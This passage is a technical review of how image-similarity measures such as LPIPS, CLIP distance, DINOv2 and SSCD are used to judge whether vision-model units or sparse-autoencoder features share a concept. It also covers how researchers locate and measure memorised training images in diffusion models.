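These correlations concern the models that people were trying to understand, so they don't directly show which distance is best for judging a unit's images. But they suggest that people make sense of a feature partly by recognising a broad category, which a distance based on fine appearance could miss.

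DreamSim complicates that suggestion because it predicts individual units' human scores better than LPIPS or DISTS, even though tuning on NIGHTS generally reduced agreement with THINGS. Its underlying networks may already have captured broad categories, and tuning may have left most of that ability intact. Computing the machine interpretability score with the same networks before tuning would help test this. If the untuned version did better, fine human judgements would be the wrong training data for this purpose.

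In the new tasks, features that were active in a small, well-defined part of an image were also much easier to understand, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the clicking task. All of these image scores compare whole photographs, so they don't measure how localized a feature's activity is. A feature that always responds to a dog's nose may have varied top images and a low score, even though people can easily point to what it detects.

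### When CLIP judges its own features

Using CLIP similarities to judge features learned from CLIP can be circular. Both come from the same kind of representation, so they may agree for reasons unrelated to what people would call a concept.

Geometry alone produces some agreement. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and an average of zero, and a feature is active on images whose embeddings have a component of t along some direction. The similarity between two such images is

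t² + (1 − t²)c

where c is the cosine similarity between the remaining parts of their embeddings. If those parts are unrelated, c averages 0 and the similarity is t². With t = 0.5, the images have an average similarity of 0.25 instead of 0, although they need not share any recognisable concept. The effect is largest for directions along which the embeddings vary most, and it would make even an arbitrary direction look somewhat coherent.

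*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reduces this risk by taking its features from CLIP ViT-L and its CLIP scores from the smaller ViT-B, which produces different embeddings. Some risk remains because both networks learned to match images with captions and may share many biases.

The check with DINOv2 is stronger because DINOv2 was trained without captions. If the features were coherent only in CLIP's representation, their images should be no more similar under DINOv2 than random images. Their similarity is 0.16, compared with 0.0135 for random images, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. The user study also supports this conclusion, since people agreed with CLIP's scores about as often as with DINOv2's. However, the study compared units only with each other, so it would not reveal a bias that raised the scores of all CLIP features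 equally.

Measured with CLIP ViT-B, the average score for features from SigLIP's last layer rose from 0.48 for the original neurons to 0.61 for autoencoders of the same width, slightly more than the rise to 0.59 for CLIP's own features. So features evidently don't have to come from CLIP to score well with it. But SigLIP also learned from captions, so CLIP may still favor the kinds of concept that captions encourage.

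Disagreement between CLIP and DINOv2 about a particular feature is harder to interpret. If a feature responds to dogs facing left and dogs facing right, CLIP may give its images a very high similarity because its embeddings barely reflect direction, while DINOv2 separates them. Whether the feature encodes one concept or two depends on whether direction matters to the question. A feature for a particular written word could also score high with CLIP and low with DINOv2, because the signs and packages that carry the word look different. The low DINOv2 score would then be misleading, since the feature does respond to one thing. A high DINOv2 score can thus confirm that a CLIP feature is coherent, but a low score doesn't prove circularity.

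DINOv2 isn't a neutral substitute for human judgement either. Colin and colleagues found that participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, but the model ranked last on whether they clicked in the right place and second to last on whether their descriptions were plausible. This shows that a representation can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it. The result concerns individual features, though, and the similarity between whole DINOv2 embeddings could still match human judgement well.

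Their own study has a mild form of the same circularity, because it uses CLIP to measure how well a written description fits a feature's images. CLIP's features scored 0.266, the highest of the four foundation models, but the two supervised transformers scored 0.273 and 0.274, so any bias towards CLIP was not enough to put it first. Six other encoders gave similar results, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.94, although all six also link images with text.

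Circularity becomes a bigger concern when researchers train models to improve the score. *MonoLoss* (2026) uses the monosemanticity score as a training objective, on the grounds that ordinary autoencoder losses encourage monosemanticity only indirectly. This could produce clearer features, but it could also produce features that group images the encoder confuses and people can easily tell apart. Both kinds of feature could score highly on the encoder used in training, so checking whether the features are clearer requires an encoder not used in training, and preferably human judgments as well.

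## Does the choice of distance change whether two units seem to encode the same concept?

The choice of distance very probably changes which units seem to share a concept, but no published study appears to have scored the same pairs of units with LPIPS, CLIP distance and SSCD. In the closest comparison, Chen and colleagues applied LPIPS, SSCD and DreamSim to single images, not to units.

Research on SAE features in image generators uses some of these tools, but not to compare concepts. *CASL* (2026) edits images through SAE features of a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. It uses LPIPS to check that an edit leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and an image-to-text CLIP score to check that the edit produces the intended attribute. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares concepts using word2vec, which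 assigns vectors to words. The average similarity between concepts fell from 0.433 to 0.344 as the noise turned into a picture. That result depends on the words attached to each concept, so two features with the same label could still have very different images.

The available evidence therefore comes from studies that compare encoders within one method, and from studies that match units without any image distance.

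### Units as points in an embedding space

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, applies the mean-embedding rule to cropped images. It also measures the redundancy of a set of m units, which is the average similarity of each unit to its closest partner:

I_red = (1/m) Σ_k max_{j≠k} cos(e_k, e_j)

Here e_k is the mean embedding of unit k. If the encoder is a CLIP model, researchers can also search for units by typing a word. In the last layer of ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained for longer, a search for "dog" matched 146 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these may respond to a breed and others to a type of coat, so they are not necessarily duplicates.

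The method can compare whole models by matching each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and averaging those similarities. By this measure, the last layers of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 were more alike than those of a ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-34, although the two ResNets share a basic design. Dreyer and colleagues used DINOv2 for this comparison, and the ranking of the two pairs might change with CLIP.

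### What the user study tested

In the SemanticLens outlier test, where two of the three sets of images came from the same neuron, people found the outlier in 85.6% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Treating the two sets with the most similar mean embeddings as the matching pair was correct in over 97% of cases.

Dreyer and colleagues compared DINOv2 with three CLIP models. They reported correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's ratings, and found that similarity scores from newer and more capable CLIP models matched people's judgments more closely. Two versions of CLIP distance can therefore give different results.

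Filtering the data may have raised the correlations somewhat. The researchers kept 59 of 108 sets of answers, dropping participants who found fewer than 55% of the outliers or whose confidence did not fall as the outlier looked more similar. This was a reasonable check on attention, but it favoured people who answered in the expected way.

A more serious limitation is that most of the questions were probably easy. If 146 of 2,048 neurons respond to dogs, only about 1 in 200 random pairs contains two dog neurons. People and encoders mostly had to separate quite different subjects, which any encoder that recognises broad categories can do. Two encoders could both score 97% on such pairs and still disagree about many pairs of dog neurons.

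Dreyer and colleagues tested neuron labels produced with different encoders, using generated images of what each label names. A score of 1 means that a neuron responded more strongly to its own label than to any other. The labelling method SemanticLens averaged 0.542 with MobileCLIP, 0.518 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.491 with a CLIP model trained on the LAION dataset. The standard errors are about 0.03, so the first two are practically tied. CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method, did best with OpenAI's CLIP, so the best encoder may depend on the labelling method.

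### Does lower redundancy mean fewer duplicates?

Dreyer and colleagues also used redundancy, measured with DINOv2, to study how training affects a network. They trained four networks on a small part of ImageNet, with and without a penalty on the activations of the second-to-last layer. The table gives the percentages for redundancy and clarity (the average similarity among a neuron's own images).

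| Network | Clarity, no penalty | Clarity, penalty | Redundancy, no penalty | Redundancy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 89.1 | 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 81.6 | 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 | 48.0 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

Redundancy fell sharply in three networks and rose slightly in the fourth. Averaging the embeddings can make two unclear neurons look alike, and the penalty made neurons clearer, which probably explains part of the fall.

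We can estimate its size by multiplying the similarity of the mean embeddings by their lengths, which gives the average similarity over individual pairs of images. For ResNet-34, assuming that matched neurons have average clarity, this average falls from about 0.39 to 0.27, a drop of 30%, compared with 47% for redundancy. The penalty still seems to reduce duplication, but by less than the drop in redundancy suggests.

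The training data also helps explain the high starting values, because it covered fewer than 40 classes and hundreds of neurons were available to represent them. Each neuron's redundancy is based on its best match among all the others, which raises the values further.

A neuron's closest partner does not necessarily encode the same concept. For example, one VGG-13 neuron responded to feathers and sunsets, but its closest partner responded only to flamingo feathers. The partner came from a version of the network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

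### Matching units by their activations

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matches units across models by their activations on 1,600 pictures from an image generator. Two units match if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. Some matched units had very similar activation maps, such as several that responded to faces, and the method groups such units into one concept.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version to much larger models. They ran 50,000 generated images through pairs of models and computed the Pearson correlation between units at matching image positions. They counted two units as a match only if each was the other's single nearest neighbour.

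The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, which shows that the procedure alone does not create the trend.

Comparing activations position by position can separate a koala unit from a eucalyptus unit without cropping, because they activate in different parts of the same photographs.

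An unmatched unit can still have a counterpart in the other model. If one model has two nearly identical koala units and the other has one, only one of the two can be its mutual nearest neighbour. Conversely, two units can match despite a low correlation, because a rule based on rank alone only requires that no other unit is closer.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, applied a similar idea to 162 models. They first reduced each model's similarities among 22,248 photographs to 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight. They then paired the dimensions of different models one to one by the cosine similarity of these weights, and corrected the result using a baseline with shuffled photographs. The average agreement of a dimension with its partners ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same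 model had a median agreement of 0.84.

People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least across models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. In 80% of the most recurrent dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or idea, and sometimes an appearance as well. CLIP distance should therefore suit the dimensions that models share. No image distance is likely to give a meaningful answer for the many model-specific dimensions whose photographs have no visible theme. But leaving those dimensions out would bias a comparison, because they contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as the shared ones did.

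### Predicting one model's concepts from another

One model may spread over several neurons what another stores in one direction, in which case no single pair of units will match. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, handle this with a method called RSVC. For each class of object, they cut images into patches and factorise a model's activations A as

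A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept, and the matching column of U gives its strength on every patch. The method extracts ten concepts per class. To test whether a second model has the same concept, it fits a weighted sum of that model's activations to predict the concept's column of U. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

One test of RSVC used a deliberately planted concept. Two networks learned to classify bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders and so helped to identify them, while for the second it appeared on half of all pictures and didn't help with classification. The second network's activations scored about 0 at predicting the first network's pink-square concept, but scored high for two other concepts. The same experiment would be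 a good test for LPIPS, CLIP distance and SSCD, because the right answer is known in advance.

One concept in a ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting a barbell. The prediction of its response from a vision transformer was too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for people around the equipment. Captions for both kinds of picture would mention the gym or weights, so the CLIP distance between them would probably be too small to reveal this difference.

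The researchers also used a replacement test to check whether such differences affect a model's decisions. They replaced the real strengths with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. Lower similarity went with larger changes in the output for concepts that matter to the classification, but made no difference for unimportant ones.

A high RSVC score means that the second model contains the information, possibly spread over many neurons. It does not show that any single unit in that model encodes the concept, which is the claim a distance between two units is supposed to support.

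### Why shared images settle so little

RSVC can also produce two concepts that have the same top images but unrelated strengths on all other images. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that their fitting procedure makes this more likely because it penalises errors on the largest values most. They therefore show the top images along with the images where the prediction is much too high or much too low.

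It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and treat similar units as encoding different concepts. Two features can respond very similarly without their Jaccard overlap exceeding 0.5, but *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* presents the rarity of overlaps above that threshold (20 pairs among about 75 million) as support for the idea that features focus on different concepts.

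Suppose two features respond only to koalas, and their activations on 1,300 koala photographs follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9. On average, they share about 9 of their top 16 images. The two sets then contain 23 different images, so their overlap is 9/23, or 0.39. With a correlation of 0.5, they share about two images, and the overlap is 0.07. Overlap depends on the exact order of the strongest responses, which small differences between features easily change.

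Sparse autoencoders also have a problem called absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. A fur feature might stop firing on koalas because a koala feature already accounts for them. The two features would then share no images, even though koalas have fur. Grandien and colleagues found that absorption systematically damages the hierarchies they studied, whether the general feature stops firing or only fires more weakly.

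### Three pairs of units

We can predict from the evidence on single images what each distance would show for three hypothetical pairs of units. The predictions in the table assume that researchers average each distance over all pairs of whole images that take one image from each unit, then compare the result with the same average for random pairs of units.

| Pair of units | LPIPS | CLIP distance | SSCD | Test that would decide |
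|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two koala units with different photographs | Different or unclear | Same | Different | New koala photographs, some mirrored |
| A fur unit and a koala unit | Same if both have grey close-ups, otherwise unclear | Partly alike | Different, unless they share photographs | Fur without koalas, and koalas without visible fur |
| Two units driven by copies of one photograph | Same if the copies line up | Same | Same | New images without copies, then masking |

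#### Two koala units with different photographs

LPIPS would probably give these units a distance near the baseline, since the koalas differ in position, pose and background. In *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026), the average LPIPS distance was 0.666 within categories and 0.719 between them, so images from the same category were about 93% as far apart as images from different ones. This is only one dataset, and its categories are its own, but koala photographs could easily show the same pattern.

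SSCD would also separate the units, because no photograph of one is a copy of a photograph of the other. It is particularly poor at grading how similar two images are when neither is a copy of the other. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) measured this on 2,541 real images. The pair at the first percentile of SSCD distance was only 4% farther apart than the closest pair, compared with about 250% for raw pixel distance. A large SSCD distance is therefore almost no evidence that the concepts differ.

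CLIP distance correctly suggests that two units encode the same concept if both respond to koalas in general. But it would also suggest this if one responded only to koalas facing left and the other only to koalas facing right. Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing both units new koala photographs and their mirror images. If one unit fires for the original and the other for its mirror image, the units respond to koalas facing different directions.

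Researchers should also correlate the two units' activations among koala photographs alone. Suppose half of the new images show koalas, and both units average 1 on those and 0 on the rest, varying independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is 0.86 over all images but 0 among the koala photographs. In that case, the units share a category but may respond to different aspects of it. With 100 koala photographs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so even a fairly small test would be informative.

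An intervention can show whether the units have the same effect on a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes an intervention on LLaVA, a language model that receives image features from CLIP. The researchers set one SAE feature to a high value, asked LLaVA to name what was in the picture in one word, and measured the CLIP similarity between its answer and the images that most activate the feature. With a blank white picture, the intervention raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. This increase was about half the difference between the scores for mismatched images and class names (0.185) and matched ones (0.283).

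If raising either koala feature makes LLaVA answer "koala", both features probably encode the category. A one-word answer would not show whether they differ in pose or in the direction the koala faces, so this test also needs the mirrored photographs.

#### A fur unit and a koala unit

Suppose the fur unit's top images show koalas, cats and woollen blankets in equal numbers. LPIPS could place the two units close together if both have many grey close-ups among their top images, although it is unreliable on textures. SSCD would place them far apart unless the same koala photographs appear in both sets.

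CLIP distance would give an intermediate value. If the average similarity is 0.7 between two koala photographs and 0.47 between a koala photograph and any other image, the average over all cross-pairs is (0.7 + 0.47 + 0.47)/3, or about 0.55. That is a third of the way from the 0.47 baseline to the 0.7 for two koala units. Two units with vaguely related concepts could give the same value, so we can't infer from it that one concept is more general than the other.

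Matching the two units' images in both directions is more informative. Every image of the koala unit has a good match among the fur unit's images, with a similarity of about 0.7. Two thirds of the fur unit's images have no good match among the koala unit's, so the average in that direction is only about 0.55. We would expect this difference if the fur unit covers a broader range than the koala unit.

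SemanticLens found a real pair of this kind. One ResNet-50 uses a neuron for a mop-like texture to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2 has a neuron specific to the dog. Comparing these two neurons using all three distances would be a simple way to start filling the gap in the evidence.

New images can separate texture from category. Rabbit fur and carpets should activate only the fur unit, and a smooth plastic koala should activate only the koala unit. Researchers can also measure how often the fur unit is active when the koala unit is, as Grandien and colleagues do to test whether a general feature accompanies a specific one. A low value could mean that the concepts are unrelated, but it could also come from absorption. Switching off the koala unit would not distinguish these explanations in an ordinary SAE, because the encoder computes each feature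 directly from the activations. Editing the fur out of a koala photograph would be a better test of what each unit depends on.

#### Two units driven by near-duplicates

Suppose the dataset contains many slightly edited copies of one photograph of a koala in a eucalyptus tree, and these copies are the top images for both units. CLIP and SSCD distances would be small, and so would LPIPS as long as the edits did not move the contents. All three distances would then support the conclusion that the units encode the same concept, even though one could respond to the koala and the other to the leaves.

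Agreement between the distances adds almost no evidence here, because the two sets are effectively copies of one photograph. Small differences between the copies may also matter. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) presents pairs of similar pictures built to require different answers to the same question, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.95 and an average LPIPS distance of 0.14. Two units that responded to opposite versions of the detail that changes the answer would look nearly identical under both CLIP and LPIPS.

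SSCD is useful here for finding the copies. Researchers can keep one image from each group, replace the others with the next most activating images, and recompute the distances. They need to check what they remove, because SSCD can falsely match images that share a template. Aubin and colleagues found that pHash, a short code based on an image's coarse pattern, gave a distance of 20 between the two unrelated bar charts that SSCD had matched, which was enough to separate them. But the two quotations beside the same portrait had a pHash distance of only 4, so text-heavy images still need a human check.

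If too few other images in the dataset activate the units, researchers can cover parts of the original photograph instead. Covering the koala should deactivate a koala unit but not a leaf unit, and covering the leaves should do the reverse. If both units respond the same way to every covered version, new photographs of koalas without eucalyptus and of eucalyptus without koalas would show which of the two subjects both units respond to.

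## What can copy detection show about generative models and their parts?

SSCD is well suited to testing whether an image generator reproduces pictures from its training data, though it gives little evidence on whether two units share a concept. Researchers also use it to test whether two generators make the same picture, and to find the neurons or attention heads that a reproduced picture depends on. SSCD is not enough by itself for this last use. Switching off a component can stop the generator from reproducing one photograph of a koala or from drawing koalas at all, and SSCD similarity to the photograph falls in both cases.

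### How a diffusion model reproduces a training image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a series of steps, often 50. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampling procedure removes part of it. The network learned to do this by predicting noise that researchers had added to training images. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects each estimate through cross-attention layers, where regions of the image draw information from the words. The model makes one estimate with the prompt (ε_p) and one without it (ε_∅), then exaggerates the difference:

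ε = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅)

The guidance scale s is greater than 1, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

A generative model normally produces different images from different noise, even when the prompt is the same. In verbatim memorisation, a prompt from the training data produces a near-exact copy of its training image whatever the noise. In template memorisation, the model reproduces only part of the training image, such as its composition or background, while other details vary.

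Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain verbatim copying mathematically, assuming the network makes the best possible estimates. If the training loss for an image x* and its prompt is low enough, the model's first estimate of the finished picture is already close to x* when it uses the prompt. Without the prompt, the first estimate is close to the average training image μ. Guidance of strength s combines the two estimates into roughly μ + s(x* − μ), which overshoots x* in the direction away from the average. Both estimates at the next step start from this step's result, so the prompt also comes to influence the estimate made without it.

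The timing of guidance also affects whether a model copies an image. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which starting guidance one step later changed the output from the memorised image to a new one. The network was the same in both runs, so copying depends on more than the network's components.

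### Do separately trained models make the same images?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave pairs of separately trained diffusion models the same starting noise and used a sampling procedure that adds no further randomness. Their reproducibility score is the probability that the two resulting images, x₁ and x₂, pass an SSCD threshold:

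RP = P(SSCD(x₁, x₂) > 0.6)

Each score is an estimate from 10,000 noise samples. Among seven models trained on CIFAR-10, even the least similar pair scored about 0.7, meaning the two models produced matching images for roughly 7,000 of the samples. The seven models included convolutional networks and a transformer, and they differed in their training and sampling procedures.

SSCD was not designed for this comparison, in which neither image is an edited version of the other. The researchers therefore added a check without an encoder, which counts two images as alike if their pixels differ by less than 15 on average on a 0–255 scale. The lowest score for any pair of models was 0.68, so the agreement is not an artefact of SSCD. Two older kinds of generator, GANs and variational autoencoders, lacked this consistency in the same kind of test, which provides an informal baseline.

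Models can agree because they copy the same pictures. To check for this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a generated image x differs from every training image y_i:

GL = 1 − P(max_i SSCD(x, y_i) > 0.6)

Large models trained on few images mostly reproduced those images, and models given the same noise reproduced the same one. With more training data, the models stopped copying and at first produced different images from the same noise. With still more data, they produced matching images again, but these images were new. The researchers infer that the models had by then learned the same underlying distribution of images. As further evidence, they trained a new model on another model's output, and the two produced matching images for 80% of noise samples.

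This is strong evidence that the models turn noise into images in nearly the same way, at least on CIFAR-10. It doesn't show whether they share internal concepts. Suppose one network has a neuron for fur, with activation f, and a neuron for leaves, with activation l. A second network could have neurons with activations f + l and f − l. If its next layer takes weighted sums, it can recover f as half the sum of these activations and l as half their difference, so both networks can produce exactly the same image. No neuron in the second network matches one in the first, although fur is a direction in both. Real networks could also differ more deeply, producing similar outputs through different intermediate features.

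One result suggests that the internal differences matter. When the researchers used the models to fill in missing parts of images, convolutional networks still agreed with one another and so did transformers, but agreement between the two types fell notably, possibly because this task gives the networks inputs unlike those in training. Two models can therefore agree on ordinary images and still respond differently to other inputs, which would be unlikely if they computed everything in the same way. Correlating their units' activations on the noise samples where their outputs agree would test for shared units more directly.

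### Locating the neurons behind a memorised image

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for neurons responsible for memorised images in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their method, NeMo, searches the value layers of cross-attention, which carry the content of the prompt into the image network. It does not use SSCD to find the neurons. Instead, it applies SSIM, the older structural-similarity formula, to the first denoising step:

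1. For ten different noise samples, subtract the starting noise from the network's first noise estimate. Memorised prompts give unusually similar differences, so the highest SSIM between any two of them indicates how strongly the model has memorised the image.
2. Switch off neurons whose activation is more than five standard deviations from its usual mean. If the SSIM score stays above 0.428, relax this limit, add each layer's most active neurons, and repeat. The value 0.428 is one standard deviation above the mean for 50,000 ordinary prompts.
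3. Switch the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time. Keep only those without which the score rises above 0.428 again.

The median number of neurons was 4 for verbatim copies and 21 for templates. For 28 verbatim prompts, a single neuron was enough. SSCD then provided a separate test of the finished images. Switching off the neurons lowered the median similarity between verbatim copies and their training images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80.

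This test hardly works for templates. Similarity to the training image was 0.04 before the intervention and 0.05 after it, so SSCD had not detected the copying even before the intervention. The researchers therefore compared the images made before and after switching off the neurons, which had a similarity of 0.05. Template images made from different noise have a similarity of 0.17 before the intervention, so switching off the neurons changed the pictures more than new noise would, but this does not prove that the template is gone. SSCD does detect some templates, as its false matches between bar charts showed. Whether it detects one probably depends on how much of the picture the template fixes.

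Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, report that other methods similarly do much worse when a model copies only some regions of an image. They found that copied regions show unusual attention to the prompt's final token in the last denoising step. This attention can be used to map where the copy is likely to be, which a single SSCD embedding cannot do.

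Switching off NeMo's neurons stops the original prompt from producing the image, but the image remains in the model. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, showed this by optimising the numerical representation of the prompt until the pruned model produced the picture again. Several of them had also worked on NeMo. They counted an image as memorised if at least one of ten generated images had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7:

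| Condition | SSCD to training image | Images still memorised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised prompts | 0.90 | 98 |
| After NeMo | 0.33 | 20 |
| After NeMo, optimised prompts | 0.91 | 99 |
| Non-memorised prompts | 0.17 | 0 |
| Non-memorised, optimised prompts | 0.48 | 0 |

The last row is the important control, because a powerful enough search could make a model produce almost any image. The researchers used 50 optimisation steps, whereas reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500. They also found that different prompts for the same memorised image produced different activations, and that different pruning methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for that image. NeMo's neurons are therefore better described as part of one route from a prompt to an image than as the place where the model stores the image. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already written something similar,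 that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out.

### Attention heads and the cost of removing a copy

In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored whole attention heads by how strongly the prompt changes where they attend. Each head's score is 1 − cos(A_p, A_∅), where A_p and A_∅ are its attention maps with and without the prompt. For memorised prompts, a few heads in the first four of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers had exceptionally high scores. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in each of these four layers greatly reduced SSCD similarity to the training image. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost none.

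Removing a head completely can damage the image, so their final method removes only the part of its output that lies along the difference between the outputs with and without the prompt. The table gives SSCD similarity to the training image and the CLIP match between image and prompt for Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Layers treated | SSCD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| First two | 0.374 | 0.289 |
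| First four | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Last four | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| All except the first four | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| All 16 | 0.069 | 0.174 |

Treating the first four layers lowers SSCD by 0.354 and CLIP by 0.042. Treating all 16 lowers SSCD by only another 0.089 but CLIP by another 0.085. This further drop in SSCD probably does not reflect less copying, because treating the first four layers already brings the score below 0.17, the average that Kowalczuk and colleagues found for non-memorised prompts. It may only mean that the picture no longer resembles its caption. The CLIP match falls to 0.174, below the 0.185 measured in an earlier experiment with LLaVA for mismatched images and class names, although the two studies may have used different versions of CLIP.

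*You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) intervenes on words instead of heads. Its method finds parts of the prompt that receive attention more than about three standard deviations above average, weakens the attention to them, and steers the image away from what the unaltered prompt would produce. The weakening could have been limited to the heads most focused on those parts, but the paper applies it to all heads in the selected layers as a strong and simple default. This fits poorly with the idea that a few heads are responsible, although intervening on every head doesn't show that every head is needed.

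For verbatim copies, their full method reduced SSCD from 0.875 to 0.079 and CLIP from 0.346 to 0.266. They allowed CLIP to fall by up to 15% from a reference of 0.299, the score for images that the model generated from a sample of its training prompts. The drop from the memorised images' score of 0.346 is 23%. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a caption written for a training image tends to fit a copy of it unusually well, and a new picture of the same subject need not fit as closely.

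### A component can hold a picture without holding its concept

Suppose a model has memorised one photograph of a koala in a eucalyptus tree and reproduces it for a certain prompt. Switching off component A makes the prompt produce other koalas in other trees. SSCD similarity to the photograph falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but the CLIP match between prompt and image stays near 0.32 because the prompt describes the new pictures equally well. Switching off component B instead makes the prompt produce empty trees, and both SSCD similarity and the CLIP match fall. Both components seem to store the photograph if judged by SSCD alone, but the CLIP scores show that only B affects the model's ability to draw koalas for this prompt.

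NeMo's results for verbatim copies look like those for component A. SSCD fell sharply while the CLIP match fell only from 0.32 to 0.31, so the neurons were necessary for the particular picture but not for its general subject. Kowalczuk and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that removing a memorised photograph of a car should leave a model able to draw cars, but removing the concept of a car should not.

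A neuron may contribute to a concept even if switching it off leaves the CLIP match unchanged, because other neurons may supply the same information. The match can also miss changes that CLIP embeddings barely reflect, such as the direction in which koalas face. Some of the neurons NeMo identified seem to be linked to a subject. Neuron 25 in the first value layer is associated with pictures of people, and neuron 221 with several podcast covers. Together they account for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Switching off as many as 750 of the identified neurons barely changed overall image quality on ordinary captions, but an average over many subjects could hide damage to one of them. A better test would be to switch off neuron 25 and generate many new pictures of people. Hintersdorf and colleagues leave the search for concept neurons to future work.

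### How the threshold changes the result

Researchers have not agreed on an SSCD value above which an image counts as memorised. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2024) follows earlier work in using 0.5 for images from text prompts. Jain and colleagues mention the same value but warn that SSCD is prone to false positives. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use 0.6 on CIFAR-10 but 0.4 on ImageNet, because ImageNet's images are more complex. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses 0.7, as do Kowalczuk and colleagues.

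The right threshold depends partly on how alike the images already are. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raises it to 0.85 because all its images show embryos. The researchers chose this value by editing real images, measuring the resulting similarities, and inspecting generated images beside their closest matches in the training data. This takes more work than reusing a threshold from another study, but it accounts for how similar the images are to begin with.

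Copy detection is particularly difficult on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that SSCD gave many false positives and false negatives on this dataset, which the researchers corrected by hand. SSCD worked well on the paper's three sets of larger images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested about a million images generated by CIFAR-10 models and found that neither SSIM nor CLIP distance reliably identified the memorised ones. It used pixel distance instead, with a separate threshold for each image.

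In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use two SSCD thresholds on CIFAR-10. They call a generated image memorised if its similarity to the nearest training image is above 0.9, and new if it is below 0.5. To encourage memorisation, they included 50 extra copies of each of 100 images in the training data. Of 25,000 generated images, 2,881 were memorised, 5,104 were new, and 17,015 fell in between. With a single threshold, about 80% of the images would have counted as memorised at 0.5, but only 12% at 0.9. The researchers left out the middle group, so their detector's success rate of over 99% applies only to images above 0.9 or below 0.5.

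Chen, Liu and Xu also report counts at two thresholds. For CIFAR-10, they divide the pixel distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. A value of 1.4 therefore means that the nearest image is at 0.7 times the average distance, and 1.6 means 0.8 times.

| Generated images | Looser threshold | Memorised (%) | Stricter threshold | Memorised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
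| Stable Diffusion | SSCD above 0.4 | 59.2 | SSCD above 0.5 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion with their main method | SSCD above 0.4 | 7.1 | SSCD above 0.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 model of Jing and colleagues | SSCD of 0.5 or more | 79.6 | SSCD above 0.9 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 model of Chen, Liu and Xu | Pixel distance below 1.6 | 5.8 | Pixel distance below 1.4 | 0.9 |

The percentages for Stable Diffusion depend on the prompts and don't describe its output in general. The zero in the second row may overstate how well the method of Chen, Liu and Xu works. The method uses SSCD during generation to push an image away from its nearest training image, and the highest remaining similarity was 0.47, just under the threshold. A stronger version lowered the highest similarity to 0.39, just under 0.4. An image with a similarity of 0.47 may look just as much like a copy to a human viewer as one with 0.51, so a different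 copy detector would be a better test of the method. The search for the nearest training image could also have missed some copies, because it used CLIP to shortlist 1,000 candidates before comparing them with SSCD.

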